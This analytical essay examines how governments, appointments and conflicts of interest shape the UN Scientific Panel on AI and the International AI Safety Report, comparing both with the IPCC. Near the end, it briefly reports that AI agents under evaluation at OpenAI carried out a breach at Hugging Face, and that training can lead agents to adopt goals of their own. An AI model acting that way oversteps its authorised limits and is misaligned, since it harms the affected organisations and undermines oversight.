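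Tol relies here on accounts by Robert Stavins, an economist who worked on the assessment. Tol does not name the countries that objected, and he is guessing at their motive when he says that they were "apparently loath" to admit that the negotiations had been in vain. He notes that contested material generally stays in the full chapters, so readers can still find it there, though far fewer people read the chapters than the summary. The deletion is therefore good evidence that governments changed the summary, but not that they changed the scientists' assessment of the research.

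Delegates went further in the second assessment. Economists had valued reductions in the risk of death by what people would pay for them. Since rich people can pay more, the method gave their lives a higher value, and poorer countries objected, especially India. The IPCC's bureau sided with the governments, and delegates disowned the chapter in the published summary. Tol treats this as political interference with academic work. But letting ability to pay determine the value of a life is partly an ethical decision, and India was entitled to contest it. A better summary would have reported both the estimates and the objection.

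The Chair decides what the Safety Report says. He and the secretariat first try to bring the Expert Advisory Panel to a consensus, and if they fail, he rules on the substance. Panel members then see a near-final version, and those who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The 2024 rules offer this only to panel members, so a government's nominee has a right to printed dissent that the report's writers lack.

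The 2024 rules give Bengio alone final authority over the text, while in the 2026 edition the writing team "jointly had full discretion" under his leadership. A disclaimer in that edition states that he has "ultimate responsibility". The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) printed a similar disclaimer in its interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Under all these statements, no government controls the text, but they do not settle whose view prevails if Bengio and a chapter's authors disagree. His would prevail if the 2024 rules still apply.

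Because the Chair has the final say, a government cannot get its way by wearing down a committee. But the text then depends heavily on his judgement and on his security in the post. The rules do not specify who could replace him. After the first edition, the UK government announced that it had agreed with the participating countries that Bengio would continue as Chair for 2025, so governments had a say in whether he stayed, even though they cannot overrule him on the wording.

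The UN Panel's members describe their report as a "broad consensus" and do not expect any member to endorse every point. They call their agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". They do not say how many objections it would take to remove a sentence, or whether a member in the minority could have asked for a note of dissent.

### The rules that resolution 79/325 left out

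Under the resolution, the Panel's members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They can also set up working groups. The resolution requires an annual report that is relevant to policy without prescribing it, and asks for scientific rigour. It does not specify who writes the first draft, how members select evidence, who reviews their work, whether they decide by consensus or by vote, how they record dissent, or whether governments may comment before publication.

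Oweke attributes these gaps to a political compromise. Governments could not agree on a longer set of principles, so they adopted a vague text. The IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart each have a plenary of all member states that makes the rules and a bureau that administers them. At the UN Panel, the co-chairs and vice-chairs must do both jobs.

UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), a news item from a UN information centre, reports that on the day the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, the British representative urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion. The July report met part of this request. It sets out the standard of broad consensus, the promise to take no instructions and who the drafting staff report to. But neither its account of the process nor the *FAQ*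 contains a set of operating procedures, so readers cannot tell from them how the members settled a disputed sentence.

Flexible arrangements were probably unavoidable in a first year with a deadline four months away, but they become a weakness when someone disputes a finding. If a member claims that the co-chairs pushed a passage through, or a government claims that someone suppressed one, the Panel will need to show that it acted properly, and for that it will need a rule it adopted before the dispute.

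The last paragraph of the resolution also lets the General Assembly decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference during its review of the Global Digital Compact, due in 2027. Governments cannot delete a sentence from the report that the Panel's members will present in May 2027, but they can change or end the Panel's mandate later that year. Members who want the Panel to survive may keep that in mind when they write, though nobody has shown that it has affected a finding.

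### What governments give and get by approving a text

A government that has approved a summary line by line cannot easily dispute its findings in a later negotiation, because its own delegates agreed to them. Even Tol, a severe critic of the IPCC, sees the value of this. He thinks that without a common base of knowledge, climate negotiators would soon be arguing about the facts instead of what to do.

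Government approval adds to the time a report takes, though it accounts for only part of it. The IPCC's approval meeting comes only at the end of a long cycle. The intergovernmental platform on biodiversity, whose member governments also approve summaries, needs about three years, according to Oweke. Even three years would be too long for much of the evidence on AI. The UN Panel's members cite a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks would be about 35 to 500 times as long by the end of a three-year cycle, and a finding about the limits of AI agents would be out of date before delegates met to approve it.

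Governments can also remove content during line-by-line approval. The summary of the UN Panel's report states that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. It also warns that concentrating AI capabilities in a few companies and countries "could enable authoritarian capture". If the report had needed such approval, American and Chinese delegates could have objected to both passages. They might have accepted the figures, since both come from published research, but the 2014 deletion suggests that good support in the literature would not have guaranteed that they stayed in.

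Tol wants to reduce the second drawback by moving the IPCC closer to universities. Foreign or environment ministries usually lead national delegations, and he argues that their interest is political. He would hand control to departments of higher education, research funding agencies or national academies of science. He expects these bodies to nominate researchers on academic merit and to be more willing to publish findings that embarrass governments, such as evidence that past climate policies failed. He compares the arrangement to central banks and budget watchdogs, which belong to the state but operate at some distance from politicians. Tol has a stake in this, because much of the research he accuses the IPCC of neglecting is in his own field and some of it is his own work. He also complains that the IPCC has long ignored him.

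Tol's best recent example does not fit his remedy very well. For the sixth assessment, he compared 24 models of how far a carbon tax would cut emissions with five studies of taxes that governments had introduced. Three of the five studies found a cut of about 0.12% for each dollar of tax per tonne of carbon dioxide, and 21 of the 24 models predicted a larger one. He complains that the assessment essentially ignored this kind of evidence when it discussed the costs of cutting emissions. But that discussion was in a chapter, and scientists write the chapters without line-by-line approval from governments. The authors may have anticipated what governments would dislike. They may also have trusted their own models too much, and Tol himself finds that the IPCC has trouble admitting its mistakes. A national academy could stop political deletions from a summary, but modellers might be no more willing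 to report that their forecasts were wrong.

Defenders of government approval can reply that approval, though not legally binding, stops governments from disowning the text later. If a research agency approved a summary, a foreign ministry that had never agreed to it could still dispute it in a negotiation. Tol accepts much of this. He wants to keep control within government because a fully academic IPCC would, he writes, lose the political buy-in on which it depends. He also believes that the IPCC won that buy-in long ago and can now be more independent without losing it. This seems too confident, because governments change, each assessment contains findings that no government has yet accepted, and Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

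On the other hand, approval commits governments only to the text they leave in. In December 2014, months after delegates had removed the passage on binding targets, negotiators in Lima gave up on such targets and turned to national pledges. Governments thus acted on much the same conclusion they had kept out of the summary. According to Tol, senior negotiators had discussed the change openly for years, so the deletion probably made little difference to them, but people who relied on the summary would not have learned there of the problem with binding targets.

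Tol thinks that political control was probably right for the IPCC in its early years, when it still had to win governments over. His reasoning suggests that the UN Panel, which is in its early years now, might also need political control. But its creators gave governments almost no control over the text, partly because countries of the global North opposed any channel for government influence. The members could therefore publish quickly, but their report commits nobody. The 117 governments that voted to appoint the members in February 2026 have not had to agree to anything the members have written since, and a disclaimer states that the report does not represent the views of the UN or the official position of any government.

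The Safety Report gets a little more commitment from governments and concedes little in return. A government whose nominee has read the near-final draft and asked for no footnote hasn't agreed to anything, but it would look odd if it later called the findings one-sided. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a stronger arrangement for the UN Panel, in which a council of states would approve the whole report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. No single country could then block the report, and countries that voted for it would find it hard to disown. A country that voted against it would be less bound by it. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the Panel's members, and could have voted against their report too.

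## National interests in appointments, hosting and endorsement

A government can influence an assessment without editing its text. It can keep a subject out of the report by helping to write the mandate. It can help choose who judges the evidence by nominating or appointing experts. If it hosts the secretariat, it employs the people who recruit writers, condense comments and keep the timetable. It can decline to endorse the report, which gives other governments a reason to take it less seriously. If it tests AI models itself, it can keep the results secret, so the experts cannot consider them.

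The bargaining over the UN Panel is fairly easy to follow because mandates, votes and lists of members are public, and the UN has put several drafts of the panel's founding resolution online. There is no comparable public record for secret test results.

### The drafts of resolution 79/325

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations as co-facilitators, who collect governments' views and turn them into a text. Consultations began in January 2025. The first outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), described a panel that would anticipate developments, give early warnings about fast-moving technologies and start its own research on gaps in countries' capacity. The co-facilitators issued the first full draft, or "zero draft", on 19 March, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a notice from CADE,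 a civil society project on digital governance. The draft's mandate, reproduced in the International Chamber of Commerce's response (ICC, 2025), still covered AI capabilities and biases in models.

By mid-May the drafts had dropped both the word "capabilities" and the panel's right to start research. The panel's task became, and remains, to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Dropping "capabilities" had little effect, since the members covered the subject in July 2026 anyway. The loss of the right to start research probably mattered more. If a government or a company keeps a test result to itself, the members can point out the gap, but they have no mandate to commission a study to fill it. The drafts don't show who asked for the change. It may have had an innocent reason, because forty unpaid people with other jobs could not have run much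 research.

Governments also disagreed about their own access to the panel. Oweke writes in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that developing countries wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and a bigger part in nominating its members. The global North opposed any such link. Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, but statements from the other side fit his account. When the resolution passed, the EU said it had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. France told the co-chairs in June 2026 that it had tried to secure their complete independence when governments were writing the mandate, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*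 (2026), an automatic and unofficial record.

The 15 May draft of the UN General Assembly resolution came closest to giving developing countries the link to the panel that they wanted. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes how this draft added a "Plenary on AI", in which states would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input. The plenary would also elect half of the committee that appointed the panel's experts. Within three weeks, the co-facilitators had removed the plenary from the draft.

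| Text (2025) | Who would choose the members | Governments' channel to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee, after open nominations | Suggestions through the Global Dialogue |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20: ten elected by the plenary of states, ten appointed by the Secretary-General | The plenary, twice a year |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General recommends, giving "due consideration" to states' nominations; the General Assembly appoints | One General Assembly dialogue a year |
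| Third revision, 24 June | As before, with at most two members per nationality | Up to two dialogues a year |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | As before, but without the nationality limit or the clause on states' nominations | Up to two dialogues a year |
| Adopted text, 26 August | As before, with both restored | Up to two dialogues a year |

The co-facilitators tried to end the talks with the fourth revision. In a letter of 17 July, Chan Valverde (2025) and her Spanish counterpart placed it under a "silence procedure", meaning that it would go forward unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. It no longer contained the nationality limit or the promise to consider states' nominations from the United Nations (2025) draft of 24 June. Both are in the resolution that the UN General Assembly (2025) adopted in August, so at least one government presumably objected in the meantime. The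 documents don't identify it, but Oweke reports that developing countries wanted a say in nominations.

The developing countries thus lost the plenary but kept some smaller provisions. One co-chair must come from a developing country, the Secretary-General must consider governments' nominees, and the co-chairs must hear governments' views in the General Assembly. In August, Iraq spoke for the developing countries' bloc, the Group of 77 and China, and said that the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core priorities.

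### The non-military limit

The limit to the non-military domain became firmer over successive drafts of the UN General Assembly resolution. The second revision used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe the commitments in the Global Digital Compact. The third applied it to the resolution itself, as Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes, and the fourth stated that the panel's activities "are limited to the non-military domain". The 2025 negotiators were therefore extending a limit that governments had accepted in the Compact a year earlier. It is not public which of them pressed for the stronger wording.

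Armed forces may be among the most consequential users of AI, but the governments that command them have excluded military uses from the assessment. In June 2026, Russia's delegate reminded the co-chairs that the report should deal purely with non-military uses. Bengio replied that they had left out military applications because the mandate required it, but that the report would cover the questions the same capabilities raise about criminals and terrorists. A model that finds weaknesses in software is as useful to an army as to a gang, so the members can describe much of the danger by studying civilian uses. However, they can't say how armies use such models or how well armies control them.

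This limit is the best-documented example of states' influence on the Panel. States set it in public, before the Panel had any findings to alter, and the members state it in their report, so readers know what is missing.

### Choosing forty from 2,600

The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required outstanding expertise in AI or a related field and excluded UN employees. The posts are unpaid. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation. There were more than 2,600 candidates for 40 places, so about one in 65 succeeded.

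In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres says the candidates went through what he calls an independent review by three UN bodies, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The agencies therefore helped to decide who joined the Panel, although governments had wanted to keep UN agencies away from the substance of its work and the rules barred the agencies' employees from being members.

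The nationality limit stops any one country from filling the Panel. It has two Americans, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer, and two Chinese members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, according to Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The limit does much less to restrain blocs or industries. Ten members, a quarter of the Panel, come from EU countries, according to the list of names in Desmarais' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, and EU governments usually take a common position in these debates. The four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms must hold their seats under other nationalities, because the two Americans are Kumar, a university professor, and Palmer, a retired one.

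All 40 members serve in a personal capacity, but some governments talk about them as if they were national representatives. In June 2026 Poland's delegate said his country was "happy and proud" that a Polish citizen was a member, and the United Arab Emirates said much the same of an Emirati. Brazil said that its member embodied the broad approach to AI that it had long advocated. These remarks suggest that a member who signed a finding against their country's interests might disappoint people at home. Members have promised not to take instructions, and nothing in the remarks suggests that anyone has broken that promise.

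### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly approved the 40 names as a single list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote. The United States had asked for the recorded vote, and Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the request.

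The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. According to the Associated Press, she also refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and criticised the "nontransparent way" the UN chose the Panel's members.

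Her complaint about regulation does not fit the Panel well, since the Panel can't regulate anything and isn't allowed to recommend policy. It fits the Dialogue somewhat better, because governments could use the Dialogue to work towards common rules. The presence of Chinese, Russian and Iranian experts is not enough to support her complaint about authoritarian influence, since they are a small minority of the 40. She has a point about transparency. The criteria and the names of the three reviewing bodies were public, but a rejected candidate or a suspicious government can't learn from them why one qualified person was chosen over another.

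Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said that, on the available information, he had close links with Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank", which raised a potential conflict of interest. The Associated Press names him as Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in the regulation and ethics of AI. The Assembly was voting on a single list, so Ukraine could not oppose him without withholding support from the other 39 experts. Ukraine raised its objection before the Panel had any findings he could influence.

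Other governments used the meeting to tell the Panel what they hoped for. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" and the Panel's methods to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Iran asked that developing countries be heard and receive impartial scientific guidance. The EU called on the members to uphold scientific excellence and independence. The UK asked for published working procedures and said the reports would have to reflect diverse perspectives. These requests follow each side's position in the negotiations quite closely. The countries that asked the Panel to work on their priorities had wanted a link to it, which those asking it to stay independent had opposed.

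Six months earlier, the UN General Assembly had adopted the resolution creating the Panel without a vote, and its record shows that no country asked for one. The United States let the resolution pass even though it was willing to stand alone that day. It forced a vote on another text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and was the only country to vote against it.

By February there was a list of names to vote on, which fully explains Ukraine's abstention and partly explains the American vote, since Lovelace objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and to how the UN had selected it. But her charge of overreach applied equally to the August resolution, which created the Panel with the same mandate while the same administration was in office. A broader retreat from international bodies may account for the rest. The United States left the World Health Organization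 and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026, a few weeks before the vote. Whatever the reason, voting no had few consequences, because the Panel already existed and the list was certain to pass.

### What governments asked for in June

On 19 June 2026, twelve days before the preliminary report came out, more than 30 delegations questioned Bengio and Ressa in the General Assembly, but no American spoke.

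Many of the requests matched the interests of the countries making them. The Group of 77 asked what the Panel would recommend on technology transfer, financing and intellectual property barriers. China, whose companies release many of their models openly, wanted it to encourage open-source AI and hoped for "practical, effective, and actionable" recommendations. India asked it to give opportunities as much attention as risks. Britain, which has a strong testing institute, preferred capacity-building that gave countries access to expertise and evaluation methods "rather than infrastructure alone", although many poorer countries were asking for infrastructure. The EU proposed nine topics for thematic briefs and asked how the Panel would keep members' employers out of its internal discussions.

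Some of these requests were incompatible. India insisted that the Panel avoid prescribing policy, while China and the Group of 77 wanted recommendations. Bengio defended the mandate, saying that the Panel makes no recommendations because it would otherwise become politicised very quickly. Ressa considered interest in the Panel healthy but distinguished it from interference. She listed safeguards against interference, such as limits on who can enter meetings and see documents.

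A match between these requests and the July report does not necessarily mean that a government influenced the report. The text was almost finished by 19 June, which left little time to change it, and any survey of AI would include many of the topics. Matches with the briefs call for the same caution. Ressa said that the members had already discussed briefs on the environment and on child safety, both of which were on the EU's list. The first brief appeared in September and was about the Hugging Face breach, which had not yet happened when the governments spoke.

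### Britain as commissioner and host

Britain has more routes of influence over the Safety Report than any single country has over the UN Panel. It commissioned the report, had a part in keeping Bengio as Chair, and houses most of the secretariat in its AI Security Institute. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) notes that the countries represented on the report's Expert Advisory Panel are those that took part in the Bletchley summit. Britain chose which countries to invite to that summit and included China but not Russia, so Russia has no nominee advising on the Safety Report, though it has one on the UN Panel.

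This close connection affects how people see the report. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, February 2025) introduced the first edition as a "U.K. government report", even though the article was about Princeton researchers who had contributed to it. A diplomat from a country without a nominee could understandably make the same mistake.

Britain also has its own interests. It builds few of the most capable models, and its influence in the field rests largely on its ability to test other countries' models and convene governments. A report that treats model testing as important helps justify the institute that houses the report's staff. The narrower scope of the 2026 edition is also closer to the institute's work. But Bengio's reasons for the change are plausible, and there is no evidence that British officials asked for it.

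The host government is also vulnerable to pressure. Its AI Security Institute relies on early access to American models, which the US government could ask developers to withhold. If the United States objected to a passage in the Safety Report, it could press the host government, which pays most of the secretariat. The secretariat does not control the text, but its staff advise on wording, and they have a reason to be cautious because their employer's main work depends on American cooperation. Nobody has shown that this has happened.

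British influence can also reach the UN Panel. In June the UK's delegate asked how the Panel would avoid duplicating other work, "including with technical safety reporting such as the International AI Safety Report", without mentioning that Britain had commissioned that report. Ressa answered that the Panel had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis of risks and cited it. This saved the members a great deal of work when they had very little time, but any slant the British host had introduced into the Safety Report could also have passed into the Panel's report, which Britain does not host.

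### The missing American endorsement

The United States did not back the 2026 edition of the Safety Report. Bengio confirmed this when the report came out, saying that the American government had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had named, did not answer a request for comment, and the administration has not publicly explained the decision. The United States may have disliked something in the text, or it may have been avoiding international commitments in general. Its vote against the UN Panel's members a few days later is consistent with either explanation.

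Endorsement of the Safety Report means rather little. Governments do not approve the report, and the countries that "back" it have mostly just nominated someone to advise the Chair, so the evidence for its findings is the same with or without American backing. The United States gave up its standing as a participant, including its nominee's right to a footnote of dissent, but remains free to dismiss the findings. It commented on the drafts, so it may have influenced the text without having to stand by it, though neither its comments nor the writers' answers are public.

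The loss of the US signature matters more to other governments than its formal weight suggests. Most frontier developers are American, and a shared account of their risks is less useful in a negotiation if the United States, which regulates them, has not accepted it as a starting point. Bengio said that the greater the consensus around the world, the better.

### Has rivalry changed the findings?

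The best evidence for the common claim that national rivalry distorts the content of assessments comes from the IPCC, where governments approve summaries line by line and have removed findings. There is no public evidence that a government has had a finding changed in the Safety Report or the UN Panel's report.

There is some evidence against this. Ressa told governments that national differences had not been the hardest part, and that members had found it "remarkably easy" to agree across them on most issues. Bengio said that no single member could veto what most of the others thought, which would make it harder for a government to block a finding through one compliant expert. Both were speaking to the governments that had appointed them, so they had good reason to describe the panel as harmonious. The text is better evidence, because it kept passages on computing power and authoritarian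 capture that were probably unwelcome to both the US and Chinese governments.

However, a published text cannot show what the members left out. Ressa also said that forty people who must agree "build toward the center", and that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". National interests could have some effect on what is left out without leaving much trace. A member who wanted to protect a government could prolong an argument until the others accepted a weaker sentence to meet the deadline. Ordinary scientific disagreement would produce the same sentence, so outsiders would need the drafts to tell the two apart.

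The evidence of lost participation is much stronger. The United States has no nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, voted against the UN Panel's members and said nothing in the June dialogue. The loss is only partial, because American companies reviewed the Safety Report and two American academics sit on the UN Panel. But neither the companies nor the academics can represent the US government or share what its agencies know.

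There is less evidence about funding. The drafts from June 2025 onwards asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources" and invited voluntary donations, and Bengio asked governments at the June 2026 meeting to pay for more in-person meetings. The Panel is short of secure funding, but the United States is not known to have promised it money, so there is no sign that rivalry has taken money away.

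National rivalry may have drawn some attention away from the Panel. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists the events that fell within about six weeks of mid-2026. The G7 brought executives of frontier developers together with leaders in Évian, the UN held its Global Dialogue in Geneva, and China prepared for its own conference in Shanghai, where it is building up a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. Ministers who can choose between an American-led group, a Chinese-led one and the UN may pay less attention to any single report. The size of this effect is unknown, and the long list of delegations in June suggests that many governments still wanted to hear from the Panel.

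Restricted access to models could damage the findings more than any of this. Washington reversed its reported request to keep new American models from Britain's institute. If it hadn't, British testers would have had less to publish, and the Safety Report would have had fewer independent results to compare with the companies' own. This would have weakened the findings without anyone changing the draft, and readers would have seen only a shorter list of studies.

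## Conflicts of interest among members and funders

A scientist who assesses an AI company's safety tests while owning shares in that company has a conflict of interest. Her shares are a secondary interest that could distort her professional judgement. Pay, grants and an employer's goals can create the same risk. She has the conflict even if she assesses the tests fairly or reaches a conclusion that costs her money. A conflict is defined by the risk of bias because other people can find out what she owns but cannot observe how she weighed the evidence.

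Bias is a slant in a person's judgement. In the United Nations report of July 2026, the UN Panel's members promised to evaluate data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". A member who is pessimistic by temperament could break that promise with nothing to gain from it. Most people with a conflict of interest commit no misconduct, which means breaking a rule, for instance by hiding shares that a member has to disclose.

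A strong view becomes a conflict of interest only when the person who holds it gains if others come to share it. Bengio's well-known views on risk, which Salvaggio (2026) criticises in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, are therefore not a conflict in themselves. A conflict can develop gradually, as a scientist builds a reputation or an organisation on a view.

It is hard to infer bias from an interest. At an event in New York on 21 September 2026, Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive and UN Panel member, was asked about a former Anthropic employee's claim that developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". She replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". An engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July had given a similar warning, so the company had an obvious interest in calmer talk. But Ressa and Bengio, who do not work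 for AI companies, also objected to the tone of the debate, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Barral's remark is therefore poor evidence that her employer's interest swayed her.

### Four remedies, from weakest to strongest

Disclosure is the weakest remedy. It lets others allow for a member's interests, but she keeps those interests and her say in the report. It also relies on her to list everything. UN Watch (2026), an advocacy group that often criticises the UN, compared the annual disclosures of the UN's human rights experts with tax filings and grant records. It counted about $88 million in outside support and said the experts had omitted $11.8 million, or 13%. The group has a political aim and estimated some of the amounts, so someone else should check the total. But it could make the comparison only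 because the experts' disclosures are public.

Under committee review, the committee, rather than the person with the interest, decides what to do about it. The committee can ask questions and treat similar cases alike without publishing anyone's financial details. However, it cannot act on interests it does not know about, and outsiders have to trust its members, who may have interests of their own.

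Recusal removes someone from a particular decision or passage. The UN Panel's executive summary illustrates AI's benefits for science with AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures. It credits the system with more than 200 million predicted structures and over 3 million users. Barral, a panel member, works for Google DeepMind. Almost any panel would have chosen the same example, so its inclusion is not evidence of influence. But a recusal rule would have let the members tell readers that she had not drafted or approved the passage.

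Recusal works less well when a member's interests relate to most of a report. An employee of a frontier developer has a stake in nearly every finding about the risks of general-purpose AI, so if she withdrew from all of them, she could contribute little. Her colleagues may also soften a passage out of courtesy to her, even when she is absent.

Exclusion, the strongest remedy, keeps people with a conflict of interest off the body. It removes an employer's direct power over an author, but the body loses that person's expertise. It usually doesn't cover former employees with friends at the company, academics who hope a company will hire them, or professors who depend on company grants. An excluded company can still choose which test results to publish and, if the rules allow it, comment on drafts.

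### Rules at other bodies

Other international scientific committees combine these remedies differently. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) compare three in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual members' disclosure forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

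The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy only after the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed its procedures in 2010, more than 20 years after the IPCC was founded. The UN Panel could point out that an older and larger body took much longer to make such rules. It could also learn from the IPCC's experience and act before a dispute arises.

Publishing declarations of interest suits the medicines agency because its experts judge products made by identifiable companies, so an outsider can match a shareholding to a decision. The IPCC's authors assess a literature that affects almost every industry, which makes such matches less informative. The UN Panel is closer to the medicines agency, because a handful of companies build the systems it writes about, and its first thematic brief was about an incident at one of them. This is a good reason to prefer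 published declarations, as Tucker and colleagues do.

The UN Panel also lacks an outside body to write its conflict-of-interest policy. Oweke explains in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the plenaries of the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity set the rules on conflicts of interest. Resolution 79/325 does not assign that job to anyone. If the Panel's members write the policy themselves, they will decide how strictly to treat their own interests.

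The UK government listed comprehensiveness, objectivity, transparency and scientific assessment as principles for the Safety Report, "inspired by best practice in similar initiatives such as those of the IPCC". Under the procedures it published in February 2024, the process should be "open and publicly known", except where government confidentiality or security classification prevents it. The published lists of the Expert Advisory Panel give each nominee's employer. In the interim report, DSIT listed Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Group as Japan's representative, among officials and professors from other countries. Readers can learn from such a list that a nominee works for an electronics company, but not whether a professor advises an AI company or owns part of one.

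According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI *FAQ*, the UN Panel relies on disclosure and service in a personal capacity to manage conflicts of interest. The FAQ mentions no review committee, recusal rule or public register. The resolution bars only employees of the UN system from membership.

### From "encourages" to "requires"

Governments made the UN Panel's disclosure rule stricter while they negotiated the resolution. The UN General Assembly draft of 4 June 2025 "encourages" candidates to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". By 17 July, the draft "requires" them to disclose "all conflicts of interest".

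The UN General Assembly kept the stricter verb in the final text of resolution 79/325. Paragraph 2 requires every candidate to disclose all conflicts of interest in full. It gives as examples any financial, professional or personal interests that "may affect" a candidate's impartiality or independence. Candidates had to supply this information with their nomination, and those who became members must keep it up to date.

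The change from "encourages" to "requires" was a clear improvement, since a candidate with something to hide could have ignored an encouragement. The effect of dropping the adjectives is harder to judge. The words "may affect" still cover potential conflicts, but the final wording does not obviously cover "perceived" conflicts, which look bad to outsiders but might not trouble the member. A member who is sure that a small shareholding would never sway her could honestly conclude that she has no conflict to report. The *FAQ* partly closes this gap by saying that the duty covers interests that "could create" a conflict.

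Neither version says who should read the disclosures or what happens after a member reports an interest. The final resolution addresses publication only for funding, in a clause introduced in the July draft, which says that voluntary contributions to the Panel should be public "in the interest of full transparency". Governments did not apply the same principle to the interests of the members who write the findings.

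### Members with company posts

Oweke counted four UN Panel members whose primary positions are at large American technology firms. The biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* support his count and list three more members with leading posts at other companies.

| Member | Nationality | Company post | Other post in the biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya | – |
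| Joëlle Barral | France | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind | – |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Research director at Meta | – |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Chief scientist at Salesforce | Professor at Stanford University |
| Andrei Neznamov | Russia | Managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank | Chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission |
| Román Orús | Spain | Co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing | Professor of physics |
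| Awa Bousso Dramé | Cabo Verde | Chief executive of CoastGIS | – |

Seven of the 40 members (17.5%) work for companies. Savarese and Orús are also professors, Savarese at a university and Orús at a research centre, so fewer than seven work only for companies. Five other members have founded or co-founded businesses. Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of an AI services firm, Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, Piotr Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions, Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, and Ressa co-founded the news company Rappler. Including these five, 12 members (30%) have founded a company or hold a leading post at one. The biographies do not show which founders still own shares, and they are too short to list members' grants, investments or consulting work.

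The limit of two members per affiliation does little to restrict company membership. No company on the list has more than one member, so the Panel could have included a second member from each of the four American firms without breaking the rule. Twenty companies with two members each could fill all 40 seats, although the requirements on expertise and balance make this very unlikely.

The companies also have very different stakes. CoastGIS has little to gain or lose from a finding about loss of control over AI, while Google DeepMind and Meta build the systems that such a finding would concern. Neznamov's post combines a commercial interest with a national one. He runs an AI unit within the bank, so Ukraine overstated his role when it claimed, as UNRIC reported, that he manages the bank. But he also chairs a national commission on AI ethics, so Ukraine was right that his links with Russian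 institutions deserved scrutiny.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief on the Hugging Face breach shows why such differences matter. AI agents carried out the breach while under evaluation at OpenAI. Tadesse's employer, Microsoft, is a major investor in OpenAI and could lose from criticism of it, while Barral's and Nickel's employers, Google DeepMind and Meta, compete with OpenAI and could gain. When it announced the brief, the Panel reported that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The first finding reflects badly on OpenAI, but the second is awkward for every company that trains agents in a similar way, including OpenAI's competitors.

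The employers therefore had conflicting interests, and the published findings do not favour the industry as a whole, which is some evidence against capture by companies. This evidence would be stronger if readers knew which members had drafted the brief and whether those with an interest in OpenAI or its rivals had recused themselves.

Members can also have a professional interest in one another's work. Balaraman Ravindran, for example, sits on the UN Panel and is India's representative on the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel, according to the UK government. Bengio leads both projects. The UN Panel relied on the Safety Report for its account of risks, so both men had to judge a source they had helped with, which can make a person slower to find fault even when no money is involved.

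### The donors

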